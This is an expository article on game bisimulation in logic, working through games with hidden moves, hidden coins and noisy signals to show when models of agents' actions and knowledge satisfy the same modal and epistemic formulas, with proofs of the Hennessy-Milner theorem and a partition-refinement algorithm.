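# Game bisimulation: proving that two models of interacting agents cannot be told apart in knowledge and action

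## Models of agents who act and know, and what it means to tell them apart

Game bisimulation is a method in logic and game theory for proving that two models of interacting agents satisfy the same statements, in a given formal language, about what the agents can do and what they know. The proof pairs states of one model with states of the other, so that paired states share the same basic facts and every step in one model has a counterpart in the other. An agent is any player in a model, such as a card player, a voter or a computer on a network.

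Bisimulation is older than its use for games. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, places its discovery in concurrency theory, the study of programs that run side by side and interact, where researchers wanted an exact account of when two processes behave alike. The logician Johan van Benthem (2002), in *Extensive Games as Process Models*, treated games as processes with two or more interacting agents and asked when two games are the same. Bisimulation also has a practical use. Checking by software whether a model has some property gets harder as the model grows, but if a small model provably agrees with a large one, it is enough to check the small one. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, used this method on a voting protocol.

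### Game structures

A game structure is a graph of states in which agents choose actions. It has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, any group of whom forms a coalition (one agent alone counts as a group);
- a set of states, one of them the initial state;
- a finite set of actions and, for each agent i and state s, a non-empty set d(i, s) of the actions available to i at s;
- transitions, which are arrows between states, each carrying a joint action, meaning one action for every agent;
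- a labelling that lists the basic facts, or atoms, true at each state, such as "the result is public" or "E has won".

At each state, all agents choose an available action at the same time, and play follows an arrow labelled with the resulting joint action. In Belardinelli and colleagues' definition, a joint action has at least one arrow leaving a state s exactly when each agent's part of it is available at s. It may have several arrows, so it determines which next states are possible but not always which one follows. Every agent always has an available action, so play never stops. To model a finished game, one adds a state whose arrows all lead back to it.

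Turn-based games fit this format if every agent except the one to move has a single dummy action, "wait". Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of a toy election in which only one of two agents, a voter and an official, has a real choice at each state. The voter picks one of two candidates and may then send a signal, over a separate channel, that flips the vote. The official then either publishes the result or suppresses it.

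Sometimes the outcome depends on the agents' combined choices, and no agent can determine it alone. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two people want to meet. The first either goes to the meeting at once or waits an hour, and the second goes at 3 pm or 4 pm local time. Suppose it is 3 pm Greenwich time, in London, in winter. Then the joint actions (go, 3 pm) and (wait, 4 pm) lead to a state where the atom "success" is true, and the other two combinations lead to failure.

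Textbooks usually draw a game as a tree, with one node for each possible history of play. A graph is more general because it can have cycles, and van Benthem allows a game diagram to be read either as the tree of all histories or as an abstract machine with states and possible steps. The list of parts does not include the agents' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) calls models without preferences game forms. An atom such as "E has won" can represent a simple goal, which is enough for most of the theory of game bisimulation.

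Models represent partial information with an indistinguishability relation ~ᵢ for each agent i. If s ~ᵢ t, agent i has the same information in both states and so cannot tell them apart. The relation is an equivalence (reflexive, symmetric and transitive), so it divides the states into cells, and i knows only which cell play is in. A game structure with such a relation for each agent is a concurrent game structure with imperfect information, or iCGS. In the toy election, the official's relation links states that differ only in what the voter has secretly done. In the meeting example, the first person does not know whether she is in London or Paris, and the second does not know whether it is winter or summer, so their relations divide the states differently.

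One rule requires an agent to have the same actions available in any two states it cannot tell apart: if s ~ᵢ t, then d(i, s) = d(i, t). Without this rule, the agent could distinguish the states by checking which actions were available. Van Benthem's *Games in Dynamic-Epistemic Logic* treats the rule as optional. It also models uncertainty more broadly than game theory's "information sets", which record a player's uncertainty only at points where that player is to move. Its relations cover every state, so a player may be unsure whose turn it is, or even whether the game is over.

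### A game with a hidden first move

The following game, again from van Benthem, is small enough to work through by hand. Agent A plays a or b. Agent E then plays c or d without seeing A's move. E wins if c follows a, or if d follows b. Let p be the atom "E has won".

| State | How play gets there | Who has a choice | p | States E cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | start | A: a or b | false | none |
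| u | a | E: c or d | false | v |
| v | b | E: c or d | false | u |
| 1 | a, then c | nobody | true | none |
| 2 | a, then d | nobody | false | none |
| 3 | b, then c | nobody | false | none |
| 4 | b, then d | nobody | true | none |

A can tell all seven states apart. E's only uncertainty is between u and v, and it lasts until the game ends, when E sees the outcome.

Logicians describe such a model with formulas that are true or false at a state. The formula ⟨c⟩p is true at a state if action c can lead from there to a state where p is true. The formula [c]p is true if every c-step from there leads to a state where p is true. (In a game with turns, "c" is short for the joint action in which E plays c and A waits.) Both are true at u, since the only c-step goes to state 1. They differ at r, where c is not available: ⟨c⟩p is false, but [c]p is true because no c-step leads to a state where p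 is false. They also differ wherever an action has several possible results and only some of them make p true.

One can nest these formulas to describe a reply. At r the formula

[a](⟨c⟩p ∨ ⟨d⟩p) ∧ [b](⟨c⟩p ∨ ⟨d⟩p)

is true: whichever move A makes, E then has a move that wins. It would be just as true if A moved in full view, because it contains nothing about knowledge.

For knowledge there is K_E. The formula K_E φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state that E cannot tell from it, the state itself included. Now suppose A has played a, so that play is at u. There ⟨c⟩p is true and ⟨d⟩p is false. At v it is the other way round. The disjunction ⟨c⟩p ∨ ⟨d⟩p is therefore true at both, and so at u

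K_E(⟨c⟩p ∨ ⟨d⟩p)

is true: E knows that one of the two moves wins. But K_E⟨c⟩p is false at u, since ⟨c⟩p fails at v, and K_E⟨d⟩p is false at u, since ⟨d⟩p fails at u itself. The same calculation at v gives the same three results. E knows that some move wins and knows of no move that it wins.

Philosophers call this the difference between *de dicto* knowledge (knowing that something of a certain kind exists) and *de re* knowledge (knowing, of a particular thing, that it is of that kind). Van Benthem compares E to someone who knows that the right partner is walking around in this city, but not who it is. Both players know about E's predicament, both know that both know, and so on. This makes it common knowledge, which in the model means that it holds at every state reachable from u by following ~_A and ~_E links in any order.

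### Strategies an agent can carry out

An agent's strategy is a function that picks, for every state, one of the actions available to the agent there. A uniform strategy picks the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. Following a non-uniform strategy would require information the agent does not have.

E has a real choice at two states, u and v, and so has four strategies. Only "c at u, d at v" always wins, and it is not uniform. The uniform strategies are "always c", which loses if A plays b, and "always d", which loses if A plays a. A has no winning strategy either, since a loses to c and b loses to d. By a theorem of Zermelo's, one player always has a winning strategy in a finite two-player win-or-lose game where all moves are open. In the open version of this game that player is E, but hiding one move leaves neither player with a winning strategy.

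van Benthem puts the difference in terms of instructions. "If A played a, play c" is useless to E. "If you know that A played a, play c" is an instruction E can always follow, because in these models agents are never in doubt about what they themselves know (here the condition happens to be false at both u and v, so the instruction never comes into force). He also shows that in a finite game the uniform strategies are exactly those one can define with conditions of this second kind, provided the language has operators for looking back at earlier moves.

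How much an agent remembers is a separate modelling choice. In their 2022 paper, Belardinelli and colleagues let a strategy depend only on the current state, reasoning that the state can already encode whatever the agent remembers. In the 2020 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues, a strategy depends on the whole history of play. There, an agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length, the agent took the same actions in both, and the agent could not tell the corresponding states apart at any step. The choice makes no difference in E's game, because E has nothing to remember.

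The strongest formulas in this subject are about strategies and belong to alternating-time temporal logic, ATL, and its extension ATL*. For any coalition A, which need not contain the player called A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the members of A have strategies that together guarantee ψ, whatever everyone else does. The goal ψ concerns the course of play, for instance "p is true at the next step" or "p is true at some point". When agents have partial information, their strategies must be uniform. So at r the formula ⟨⟨E⟩⟩(p at some point) is false, though it would be true if A moved openly.

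"Always c" is uniform and wins from u, although E has no way of knowing that it wins. Whether E has the ability to win at u therefore depends on how ability is defined, and Belardinelli and colleagues in 2022 use two definitions. Objective ability requires only a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, while subjective ability requires one that succeeds from every state that some member of the coalition considers possible. At u, E has the objective ability to win but not the subjective ability.

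### When two models count as alike

E has trouble telling u from v as an agent inside a model, whereas someone comparing two models from outside can inspect every state of both and is limited only by the language used to describe them. Two models, each with a chosen state, cannot be told apart in a given logic if exactly the same formulas of that logic are true at the two chosen states.

Whether two models can be told apart depends on the logic used, so it is essential to specify it. The game above and the version of it in which A moves openly have identical states, moves and atoms, so at r every formula built from p, ⟨a⟩, [a] and similar operators has the same truth value in both. Some formulas differ in truth value once K_E is added to the language. For example, [a]K_E⟨c⟩p is true at the start of the open game, where E sees that A has played a and so knows that c wins, but false at the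 start of the hidden one. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finer way of comparing games goes with a language in which more distinctions can be expressed.

Isomorphism requires two models to have the same structure, state for state and arrow for arrow, so it separates some models that no one could tell apart by observation. Sangiorgi gives a simple example. One machine has two states and alternates between them, doing a on the way out and b on the way back. Another has three states. It does a to get from the first to the second, b to get from the second to the third, and a to get from the third back to the second. Both machines can only do a, b, a, b and so on forever, but they are not isomorphic because their states can't be matched one to one.

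The opposite extreme is to compare only the sequences of actions that two models allow. Models that agree on these are trace equivalent, and for agents who make choices the test is too loose. van Benthem illustrates this with a standard pair of machines:

- The first machine does a and reaches a state from which both b and c are possible.
- The second machine has two different a-steps from its starting state. After one of them only b is possible, and after the other only c.

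Both machines produce the complete sequences ab and ac and no others. In the first, the choice between b and c comes after a, but in the second it has already been made by the time a is over. A formula can express this difference. Let ⊤ be a formula that is true everywhere, so that ⟨b⟩⊤ means that b is possible. Then ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨c⟩⊤), "a can lead to a state where b and c are both possible", is true at the start of the first machine and false at the start of the second.

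Sangiorgi illustrates the pair with two vending machines. In the first, a customer inserts a coin and then presses the button for tea or for coffee. In the second, inserting the coin leads unpredictably to a state where only the tea button works or to one where only the coffee button works. Both machines allow the same sequences of actions, but a customer who wants tea can get stuck at the second. With two players, the machines also differ in who chooses between b and c. If E makes the a-step and A makes the next one, A chooses in the first machine, whereas E chooses in the second by picking one a-step over the other. These differences depend on a single state having two a-steps that lead to different states. Where each action has at most one result, models that allow the same sequences, with the same atoms true along the way, also offer the same choices at every point.

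The comparison should ignore the number of states and track the choices open at each moment. A bisimulation does this. It is a relation whose paired states agree on basic facts and can match each other's steps. A bisimulation links the two-state loop to the three-state one, but none links the starting states of the two machines that produce ab and ac.

A game bisimulation is a bisimulation between two game structures. A bisimulation game, by contrast, is a test on a pair of models. An imaginary player called Spoiler takes steps meant to expose a difference, and a second player, Duplicator, tries to answer each with a matching step in the other model.

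## Matching actions and knowledge step by step

Two kinds of link join the states of a concurrent game structure with imperfect information: arrows for joint actions, and the relations ~ᵢ for what each agent cannot tell apart. A bisimulation has to match both. Let M and N be two such structures with the same agents, the same names for actions and the same atoms. A bisimulation between M and N is a non-empty relation Z between their states such that, whenever s Z t, the following hold:

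- atoms: exactly the same atoms are true at s and at t;
- action zig: if an a-arrow leads from s to s′, then an a-arrow leads from t to some t′ with s′ Z t′;
- action zag: if an a-arrow leads from t to t′, then an a-arrow leads from s to some s′ with s′ Z t′;
- knowledge zig: for every agent i, if s ~ᵢ s′, then t ~ᵢ t′ for some t′ with s′ Z t′;
- knowledge zag: for every agent i, if t ~ᵢ t′, then s ~ᵢ s′ for some s′ with s′ Z t′.

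The letter a stands for any joint action. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation links them. Blackburn and van Benthem, in *Modal Logic*, call the two halves of the matching Zig and Zag. The Open Logic Project's *Bisimulations*, a chapter of a free textbook, calls them "forth" and "back".

The knowledge clauses are the action clauses with ~ᵢ in place of an arrow. Van Benthem calls the definition predictable because the language combines a language for actions with a language for knowledge, and the definition combines their zigzag conditions. Theorems about graphs with labelled arrows therefore also apply to models of action and knowledge, with the agents' names as additional labels.

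Logicians, set theorists and concurrency theorists discovered bisimulation independently, according to *Origins of Bisimulation and Coinduction*. The logicians' version came from van Benthem's 1976 dissertation, whose history he recounts in *Dynamic Bits and Pieces* (1997). He wanted to know which statements of first-order logic, where one can quantify over states directly, have an equivalent built from operators like ⟨a⟩ and [a]. Krister Segerberg had already studied functions between models that satisfy a zigzag-like condition. Van Benthem replaced the function with a relation and called it a "p-relation", a name that has since fallen out of use. In computer science, Hennessy and Milner defined an equivalence between processes around 1980 and introduced a modal logic to make it easier to accept. Park refined their equivalence slightly in 1981, and the result was bisimulation, according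 to Stirling's *Bisimulation and Logic*.

### A hidden coin

In the game with the hidden first move, final states 1 and 4 differ only in how play reached them, as do 2 and 3. Merging each pair gives a game G with five states: r, where A plays a or b; u and v, where E plays c or d; and win and lose, where both agents wait forever, following an arrow back to the same state. The atom p is true only at win. A can tell all five states apart, but E cannot tell u from v. The merging is a bisimulation that links 1 and 4 to win and 2 and 3 to lose.

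Now suppose that a coin falls inside a closed box when A moves. Neither player sees how it lands, and nothing depends on the result. In the new game, H, action a leads from r′ to uH or uT (heads or tails), and b leads to vH or vT. A knows which move it made but not how the coin fell, so A cannot tell uH from uT, or vH from vT. E cannot tell any of the four apart. H has seven states, and the relation Z has seven pairs. For each pair, the table gives everything the clauses refer to, including the agents' cells.

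| Pair | p | Arrows in G | Arrows in H | A's cells in G and H | E's cells in G and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, r′ | false | a to u; b to v | a to uH, uT; b to vH, vT | {r}; {r′} | {r}; {r′} |
| u, uH | false | c to win; d to lose | c to win′; d to lose′ | {u}; {uH, uT} | {u, v}; {uH, uT, vH, vT} |
| u, uT | false | c to win; d to lose | c to win′; d to lose′ | {u}; {uH, uT} | {u, v}; {uH, uT, vH, vT} |
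| v, vH | false | c to lose; d to win | c to lose′; d to win′ | {v}; {vH, vT} | {u, v}; {uH, uT, vH, vT} |
| v, vT | false | c to lose; d to win | c to lose′; d to win′ | {v}; {vH, vT} | {u, v}; {uH, uT, vH, vT} |
| win, win′ | true | wait to win | wait to win′ | {win}; {win′} | {win}; {win′} |
| lose, lose′ | false | wait to lose | wait to lose′ | {lose}; {lose′} | {lose}; {lose′} |

The atoms clause holds because p has the same value at both states in each row. To check the action clauses, we compare the two columns of arrows. In the row for r and r′, the a-arrow to u matches the a-arrow to uH, since Z links u to uH. In the other direction, the single a-arrow to u matches both the a-arrow to uH and the one to uT. In every other row, each action has one arrow on each side, and Z links the two states these arrows reach.

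The cells are matched the same way. In the row for u and uH, A's cell in H contains uH and uT, both linked to u, which is the only state in A's cell in G. E's cell in G contains u and v, and v can be matched with vH or vT. Each of the four states in E's cell in H is linked to u or v. All the clauses hold, so r and r′ are bisimilar.

### Why bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas

We check a table like this one so that we can apply the invariance theorem. The theorem covers formulas built from atoms with ¬, ∧, ⟨a⟩ for every joint action a, and K_i for every agent i. ([a]φ abbreviates ¬⟨a⟩¬φ, so it needs no separate case.) If Z is a bisimulation between M and N and s Z t, then every such formula is true at s exactly when it is true at t.

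The proof is by induction on how the formula is built. We assume the claim for the parts of a formula at every pair in Z, then derive it for the whole. The assumption must cover every pair because the operators take the argument from one pair to another.

- Atoms. The atoms clause gives the claim directly.
- ¬φ. By the induction hypothesis φ has the same truth value at s and t, so ¬φ does too. No clause of the definition comes in. But the hypothesis has to run in both directions, since ¬φ passes from s to t only if φ passes from t to s.
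- φ ∧ ψ. Both parts have the same truth values at s and t, so the conjunction has too.
- ⟨a⟩φ. Suppose it is true at s. Then an a-arrow leads from s to some s′ where φ is true. Action zig supplies a t′ such that an a-arrow leads from t to t′ and s′ Z t′. By the hypothesis φ is true at t′, so ⟨a⟩φ is true at t. To get from t to s, use action zag.
- K_i φ. Suppose it is true at s, and let t′ be any state with t ~ᵢ t′. Knowledge zag supplies an s′ with s ~ᵢ s′ and s′ Z t′. Since i knows φ at s, φ is true at s′, and by the hypothesis it is true at t′. That holds for every choice of t′, so K_i φ is true at t. To get from t to s, use knowledge zig.

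Zig preserves ⟨a⟩φ from M to N because ⟨a⟩φ needs only one suitable state, while K_i φ needs zag because φ must hold at every state agent i considers possible. A relation that satisfies only the zig clauses is a simulation, which is weaker and guarantees nothing about knowledge in N. If a simulation also satisfies the atoms clause, the formulas it preserves from M to N are those built from atoms and negated atoms with ∧, ∨ and ⟨a⟩.

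In the example, the theorem settles every question of this kind about H. At uH, E knows that c or d wins but does not know of either one that it wins, because the same is true at u.

The theorem extends to richer languages. Common knowledge among a group is one case, because one can match a chain of ~ᵢ links one step at a time, as Canavoi and Otto (2019), in *Cayley Structures and Common Knowledge*, point out. A larger extension is the modal mu-calculus, which allows formulas to refer to themselves. An example is van Benthem's definition of a winning position, adapted here to G with two more atoms that mark whose turn it is:

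W holds at a state exactly when p holds there, or it is E's turn and some move of E leads to a state where W holds, or it is A's turn and every move of A leads to a state where W holds.

The mu-calculus assigns W the smallest set of states that satisfies this equation. This set can be found in stages, by substituting the empty set for W on the right and then repeating with each result. In G the stages are {win}, then {win, u, v}, then {win, u, v, r}, after which nothing changes. Each stage corresponds to an ordinary formula (the second is "p, or a single move of E reaches p"), so the invariance theorem covers it. On infinite models there can be infinitely many stages, and W is then equivalent to an infinitely long disjunction. The induction works for such disjunctions just as it does for ∧. Stirling uses this argument to prove that bisimilar states satisfy the same mu-calculus formulas.

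W is true at r because the equation lets E move differently at u and at v, even though E has no uniform winning strategy in G. This induction does not cover formulas of the form ⟨⟨E⟩⟩ψ with uniform strategies. These formulas need stronger matching conditions.

First-order logic can express that at least two different a-arrows leave a state, which is true at r′ and false at r. No formula built from ⟨a⟩ and K_i can express this, because by the invariance theorem such formulas have the same truth value at both states. Van Benthem proved in 1976 that a first-order formula about one state has a modal equivalent if and only if its truth value never differs between bisimilar states. Canavoi and Otto proved the corresponding result for models of knowledge with a language that includes common knowledge, both for all models and for finite models only. Janin and Walukiewicz showed that the mu-calculus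 expresses exactly the bisimulation-invariant properties definable in monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of states.

### What E may learn without any difference to the formulas

If the box is open, E sees the coin after A's move but still not the move itself. E's cells in H become {uH, vH} and {uT, vT}. The same seven pairs still form a bisimulation. At the pair u, uH, knowledge zig requires a partner for v that E cannot tell from uH, and vH qualifies. The other rows work the same way. E has learned how the coin fell, but no atom in the language mentions the coin. With an extra atom for "heads", the match would fail, because u could agree with only one of uH and uT, and the a-arrow to the other would have no match.

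A weighted coin would pass as well. Suppose it lands heads nine times in ten after a and one time in ten after b. A sensible E who sees heads would bet on a and play c. But the game structure is the same as with a fair coin, because it includes only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

If E receives a signal that reveals A's move however the coin lands, E's cells become {uH, uT} and {vH, vT}, and no bisimulation links r to r′ any more. If one did, action zig for the a-arrow from r to u would require u to be linked to uH or uT. Since u ~_E v, knowledge zig for E would then require v to be linked to uH or uT. But c leads from v to lose, and from uH and uT only to win′, which has different atoms, so knowledge zig fails for E.

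A formula also shows this difference. K_E⟨c⟩p is false at u but true at uH and uT, where E now knows that c wins. At the starting states, ⟨a⟩K_E⟨c⟩p is true at r′ and false at r. By the invariance theorem, this formula rules out every bisimulation linking r and r′, not only the relation with the seven pairs. The signal need not be reliable. If a bell may ring after a but never rings after b, then a can lead to a state where E knows that c wins, and the match fails there.

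### From agreement on formulas back to a bisimulation

The formula K_E⟨c⟩p came from a failed match. On finite models, some formula always separates two states that are not bisimilar, so states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. This is the Hennessy-Milner property. It is a special case of van Benthem's 1976 result, and Hennessy and Milner rediscovered it for processes. Together with invariance, it makes up the Hennessy-Milner theorem.

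The proof takes the relation "satisfies the same formulas", written s ≡ t, and shows that it is itself a bisimulation. The atoms clause is immediate. For action zig, suppose that s ≡ t and that an a-arrow leads from s to s′. Suppose also that no a-arrow from t leads to a state that agrees with s′ on all formulas. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the states that the a-arrows from t reach; there are finitely many. For each tₖ there is a formula ψₖ that is true at s′ and false at tₖ. (If the disagreement goes the other way, take the negation.) Then

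⟨a⟩(ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ)

is true at s, because of s′, and false at t, because each tₖ makes one of the conjuncts false. That contradicts s ≡ t. If t has no a-arrow at all, ⟨a⟩⊤ already separates the two states.

The same argument proves the knowledge zig clause. Let s ~ᵢ s′ and let t₁, …, tₙ be the states that agent i cannot tell from t. If none of them agrees with s′, then for each tₖ there is a formula ψₖ that is true at s′ and false at tₖ. So "i considers ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ possible", in symbols ¬K_i¬(ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ), is true at s and false at t. The zag clauses follow by exchanging the roles of s and t.

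The proof uses finiteness only once, to combine the ψₖ into one formula. It is enough that each state has finitely many arrows for each action and that each agent's cells are finite. Such models, called image-finite, can still have infinitely many states.

An example in *Properties of Hennessy-Milner Logic*, lecture notes by Noll and Thiemann, shows why some such condition is necessary. It can be described using two machines, each with one button. On the first machine, the first press sets a counter to some number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the button then works exactly n more times. The second machine is the same, except that its first press can also lead to a state from which the button works forever.

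The starting states are not bisimilar. The first machine can match the step into the "forever" state only by stepping to a state with n presses left, for some n, and after n more presses its button stops working while the other machine's button still works. Yet no formula separates the starting states. The depth of a formula is the largest number of operators nested inside one another. Whether a formula of depth k is true depends only on what can happen within k steps, and for k steps the "forever" state allows the same things as the state with exactly k presses left. So if ⟨a⟩φ is true because φ holds in the "forever" state, φ also holds in a state that the first machine can step to.

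The mu-calculus, a more expressive language, has a formula for "the presses must come to an end", which separates the two machines. But Stirling describes two infinite models that satisfy the same mu-calculus formulas and are not bisimilar. For each mu-calculus formula that is true anywhere, the first starting state has an a-arrow into a finite model of it. The second has all these arrows and also an a-arrow back to itself, so the choice of model can be put off forever. The two states agree on ⟨a⟩φ because it is true at both if φ can be true at all and false at both otherwise. Van Benthem notes that if the language allows infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions, states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar on arbitrary graphs.

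Even where the converse holds, it may not be possible to compute the bisimulation. Takeda and Yokoyama (2026), in *Bisimulations in second-order arithmetic*, analysed how strong the axioms must be to prove the theorem. Their result implies that on image-finite models with infinitely many states, there is in general no way to compute a bisimulation between states that satisfy the same formulas. On finite models, algorithms can find one.

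### Spoiler and Duplicator

In the bisimulation game between Spoiler and Duplicator, one pebble starts on a state s of M and another on a state t of N. In each round, Spoiler moves one of the pebbles along an a-arrow or a ~ᵢ link, and Duplicator must move the other along an arrow or link with the same label. Duplicator loses if no such move exists, or as soon as the pebbles lie on states with different atoms. If play goes on forever, Duplicator wins.

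Two states are bisimilar exactly when Duplicator can always win from them. At every position in a bisimulation, the atoms agree and the zigzag conditions guarantee Duplicator a reply that leads to another position in the bisimulation, so Duplicator never loses. Conversely, the positions from which Duplicator can always win form a bisimulation.

Played on G and the version of H with the revealing signal, the game lasts three rounds:

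1. Spoiler moves from r to u by a. Duplicator answers with uH or uT.
2. Spoiler moves from u to v along ~_E. Duplicator has to stay within {uH, uT}.
3. Spoiler moves from v to lose by c. Duplicator can only go to win′, where p is true, and loses.

The separating formula ⟨a⟩K_E⟨c⟩p has three nested operators, one for each round. In general, with finitely many labels and atoms, Duplicator can survive k rounds exactly when the two states agree on all formulas of depth at most k. Canavoi and Otto use this bounded version of the game throughout. It also explains why no formula separates the button machines, even though Spoiler wins the unbounded game on them. Spoiler wins by stepping into the "forever" state, but Duplicator can answer with a counter large enough to survive any number of rounds fixed in advance.

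### One formula for a whole game

On a finite model one can go further and write a formula that is true at exactly the states bisimilar to a given one. It is called the characteristic formula of that state. Van Benthem's construction starts by giving each state a tag, a formula that is true there and at no other state of the model (bisimilar states share a tag). In G the following will do:

- r: ¬p ∧ ⟨a⟩⊤
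- u: ¬p ∧ ⟨c⟩p
- v: ¬p ∧ ⟨d⟩p
- win: p
- lose: ¬p ∧ ⟨wait⟩⊤

Write T_u for the tag of u, and so on. Next come laws that describe the links between tags. For u they are

T_u → ⟨c⟩T_win ∧ [c]T_win ∧ ⟨d⟩T_lose ∧ [d]T_lose

T_u → K_A T_u ∧ ¬K_E¬T_v ∧ K_E(T_u ∨ T_v)

together with [x]⊥ for every other joint action x, where ⊥ is a formula that is false everywhere, so that no x-arrow can exist. The characteristic formula of r requires T_r to be true now. It also requires that, at every state one can reach by arrows and ~ᵢ links, exactly one tag is true and all the laws hold.

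If this formula is true at a state t of some other model, we can relate each state reachable from t to the state of G whose tag is true there. The parts with ⟨c⟩ and ¬K_E¬ guarantee that every link in G has a match, and the parts with [c] and K_E exclude links that G does not have. This relation is therefore a bisimulation, so t is bisimilar to r. The formula is true at r′ in the hidden-coin game, but it is false with the revealing signal because ¬K_E¬T_v fails at uH.

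The basic language, built from ⟨a⟩ and K_i, cannot express "at every state one can reach". *Characteristic Formulae for Fixed-Point Semantics* (2009) explains that a formula of this language describes only a finite initial part of a process. In G, for example, play at win goes on waiting forever. A game just like G, except that p became false after a thousand rounds of waiting, would agree with G on every formula of depth below a thousand. The mu-calculus can express the phrase by self-reference, though the basic language is sufficient for finite models without cycles. Stirling notes that one can test whether a model, perhaps an infinite one, is bisimilar to a given finite model by checking whether a single formula is true in it.

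### Proofs checked by computer

Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, formalised both directions of the Hennessy-Milner theorem for image-finite graphs with arbitrary labels. Lean is a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. Its automation proved every case of the induction for invariance, needing only a small hint for ⟨a⟩φ. The converse took more work by hand, using an argument similar to the one above. Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, then added atoms and derived the theorem from a general library for modal logic, which reduced the code specific to Hennessy-Milner logic by 67 per cent.

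Neither formalisation deals with games specifically, but the labels are arbitrary, so agents' names can serve as labels alongside joint actions, and K_i is then the operator [i]. Girlando and Montesi define bisimilarity by steps alone and assume separately that bisimilar states agree on atoms. This assumption fails in G, where win and lose are bisimilar because waiting is all that ever happens at either, but p is true at only one of them. One fix is to turn p into a label, with an arrow from every state where p is true back to itself. The formula ⟨p⟩⊤ then replaces the atom, and the version without atoms applies to G and H, placed side by side as one graph.

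## Finding a bisimulation, refuting one, and proving that a notion cannot be expressed

The proof that a hidden coin makes no difference to E's game followed a procedure that works for many logics of action and knowledge:

1. Fix the logic by listing its operators.
2. For each operator, read a pair of zigzag clauses off its truth condition.
3. Propose a relation Z that links the two states in question.
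4. Check the atoms and every clause at every pair in Z.
5. Conclude from the invariance theorem that linked states satisfy the same formulas.

Step 2 is mechanical when the truth condition refers to the states at the other end of some link. K_i φ concerns the states that ~ᵢ links to the current one, so its clauses match ~ᵢ links. An operator meaning "true at every state of the model" in effect links every state to every other, so its clauses require each state of either model to have a partner in the other. If the language lacks an operator, the definition omits that operator's clauses. Each language therefore gets its own notion of bisimulation, with only the clauses it needs (Demey 2010, *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*).

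For step 3, one can start with a single pair and add whatever pairs the clauses require. If r is linked to r′ in the games G and H, then uH and uT need partners, since a leads to both. Both can be paired only with u, because c must win there. Continuing like this produces the seven pairs of the earlier table. Leaving out the pairs (u, uT) and (v, vT) would break action zag at r, r′, even though r and r′ are bisimilar. So a broken clause refutes only the proposed relation, and another relation may still link the same two states.

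### Computing the largest bisimulation

One can avoid guesswork because any union of bisimulations between M and N is again a bisimulation. Suppose the union links s to t, and an a-arrow leads from s to s′. Some bisimulation Z₁ in the union links s to t, so by action zig for Z₁, there is an a-arrow from t to some t′ with s′ Z₁ t′. The union contains Z₁, so it also links s′ to t′. The other clauses work the same way. Therefore, if any bisimulation between M and N exists, the union of all of them is the largest one, and it links exactly the bisimilar states.

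The largest bisimulation between a model and itself is an equivalence relation, because the identity relation is a bisimulation, reversing a bisimulation gives another, and so does chaining two together. Bisimilarity therefore divides the model's states into classes. To compare a state in one model with a state in another, we can place the models side by side as one graph and check whether the two states fall into the same class.

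On a finite model, partition refinement finds the classes of bisimilar states. It starts by putting all states with the same atoms into one block, then splits blocks in rounds. Two states stay together in a round only if their links for each joint action, and for each agent, lead to the same blocks. The algorithm stops when a round splits no block.

This never separates bisimilar states. Two bisimilar states start in the same block, and as long as all bisimilar states are together, any link from one has a matching link from the other into the same block. Conversely, once a round changes nothing, the relation "in the same block" satisfies every clause, so it is a bisimulation. Every round except the last adds at least one block, so a model with n states needs at most n rounds.

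Let J be a noisy version of the game with the hidden first move. The moves and the winning replies are as before, but playing a may now cause a crash or a bang, which both players hear; a click, which only E hears; or no sound. Playing b is always silent.

| State | Arrows | A's cell | E's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | a to crash, bang, click, quiet; b to v | {r} | {r} |
| crash | c to win; d to lose | {crash} | {crash} |
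| bang | c to win; d to lose | {bang} | {bang} |
| click | c to win; d to lose | {click, quiet} | {click} |
| quiet | c to win; d to lose | {click, quiet} | {quiet, v} |
| v | c to lose; d to win | {v} | {quiet, v} |
| win | wait to win | {win} | {win} |
| lose | wait to lose | {lose} | {lose} |

The atom p is true only at win, so the algorithm starts with two blocks, {win} and everything else.

- Round 1 separates states by their moves. Only r allows a and b, and only lose, among the states without p, allows both players to wait. From v, c leads into the large block, whereas from the four states after a it leads to win. The blocks are now {win}, {lose}, {r}, {v} and {crash, bang, click, quiet}.
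- Round 2 splits off quiet, the only state of the last block where E cannot rule out v.
- Round 3 splits off click. There, A cannot rule out quiet, but at crash and bang A can.
- Round 4 changes nothing. From crash and from bang, every kind of link leads to the same blocks.

So crash and bang are bisimilar, and no other two states are.

The smallest equivalent model, the bisimulation contraction, has one state for each block. It has a link of a given kind from block B to block C whenever some state in B has such a link to a state in C. The choice of state in B doesn't matter, because all states in B link to the same blocks. For the same reason, the new indistinguishability relations are still equivalence relations, and agents still have the same actions in states they cannot tell apart. The contraction of J has seven states, with crash and bang merged into one "loud noise". Linking each state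 of J to its block gives a bisimulation, so r satisfies the same formulas in both models. No model with fewer states can match every state of J, because a state bisimilar to members of two different blocks would make those members bisimilar to each other.

### Turning a broken match into a formula

The record of the rounds also gives a separating formula for any two states that end up in different blocks. For example, round 3 separated crash and click because A at click cannot rule out quiet. To use this, we need a formula that is true at crash and false at quiet. Round 2 separated crash and quiet because E at quiet cannot rule out v, so we first need a formula that is true at crash and false at v. The formula ⟨c⟩p from round 1 is one.

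Working back up, K_E⟨c⟩p is true at crash and false at quiet, and

K_A K_E⟨c⟩p

is true at crash and false at click. After a crash, A knows that E knows that c wins. After a click, E knows that c wins, but A does not know that E knows it.

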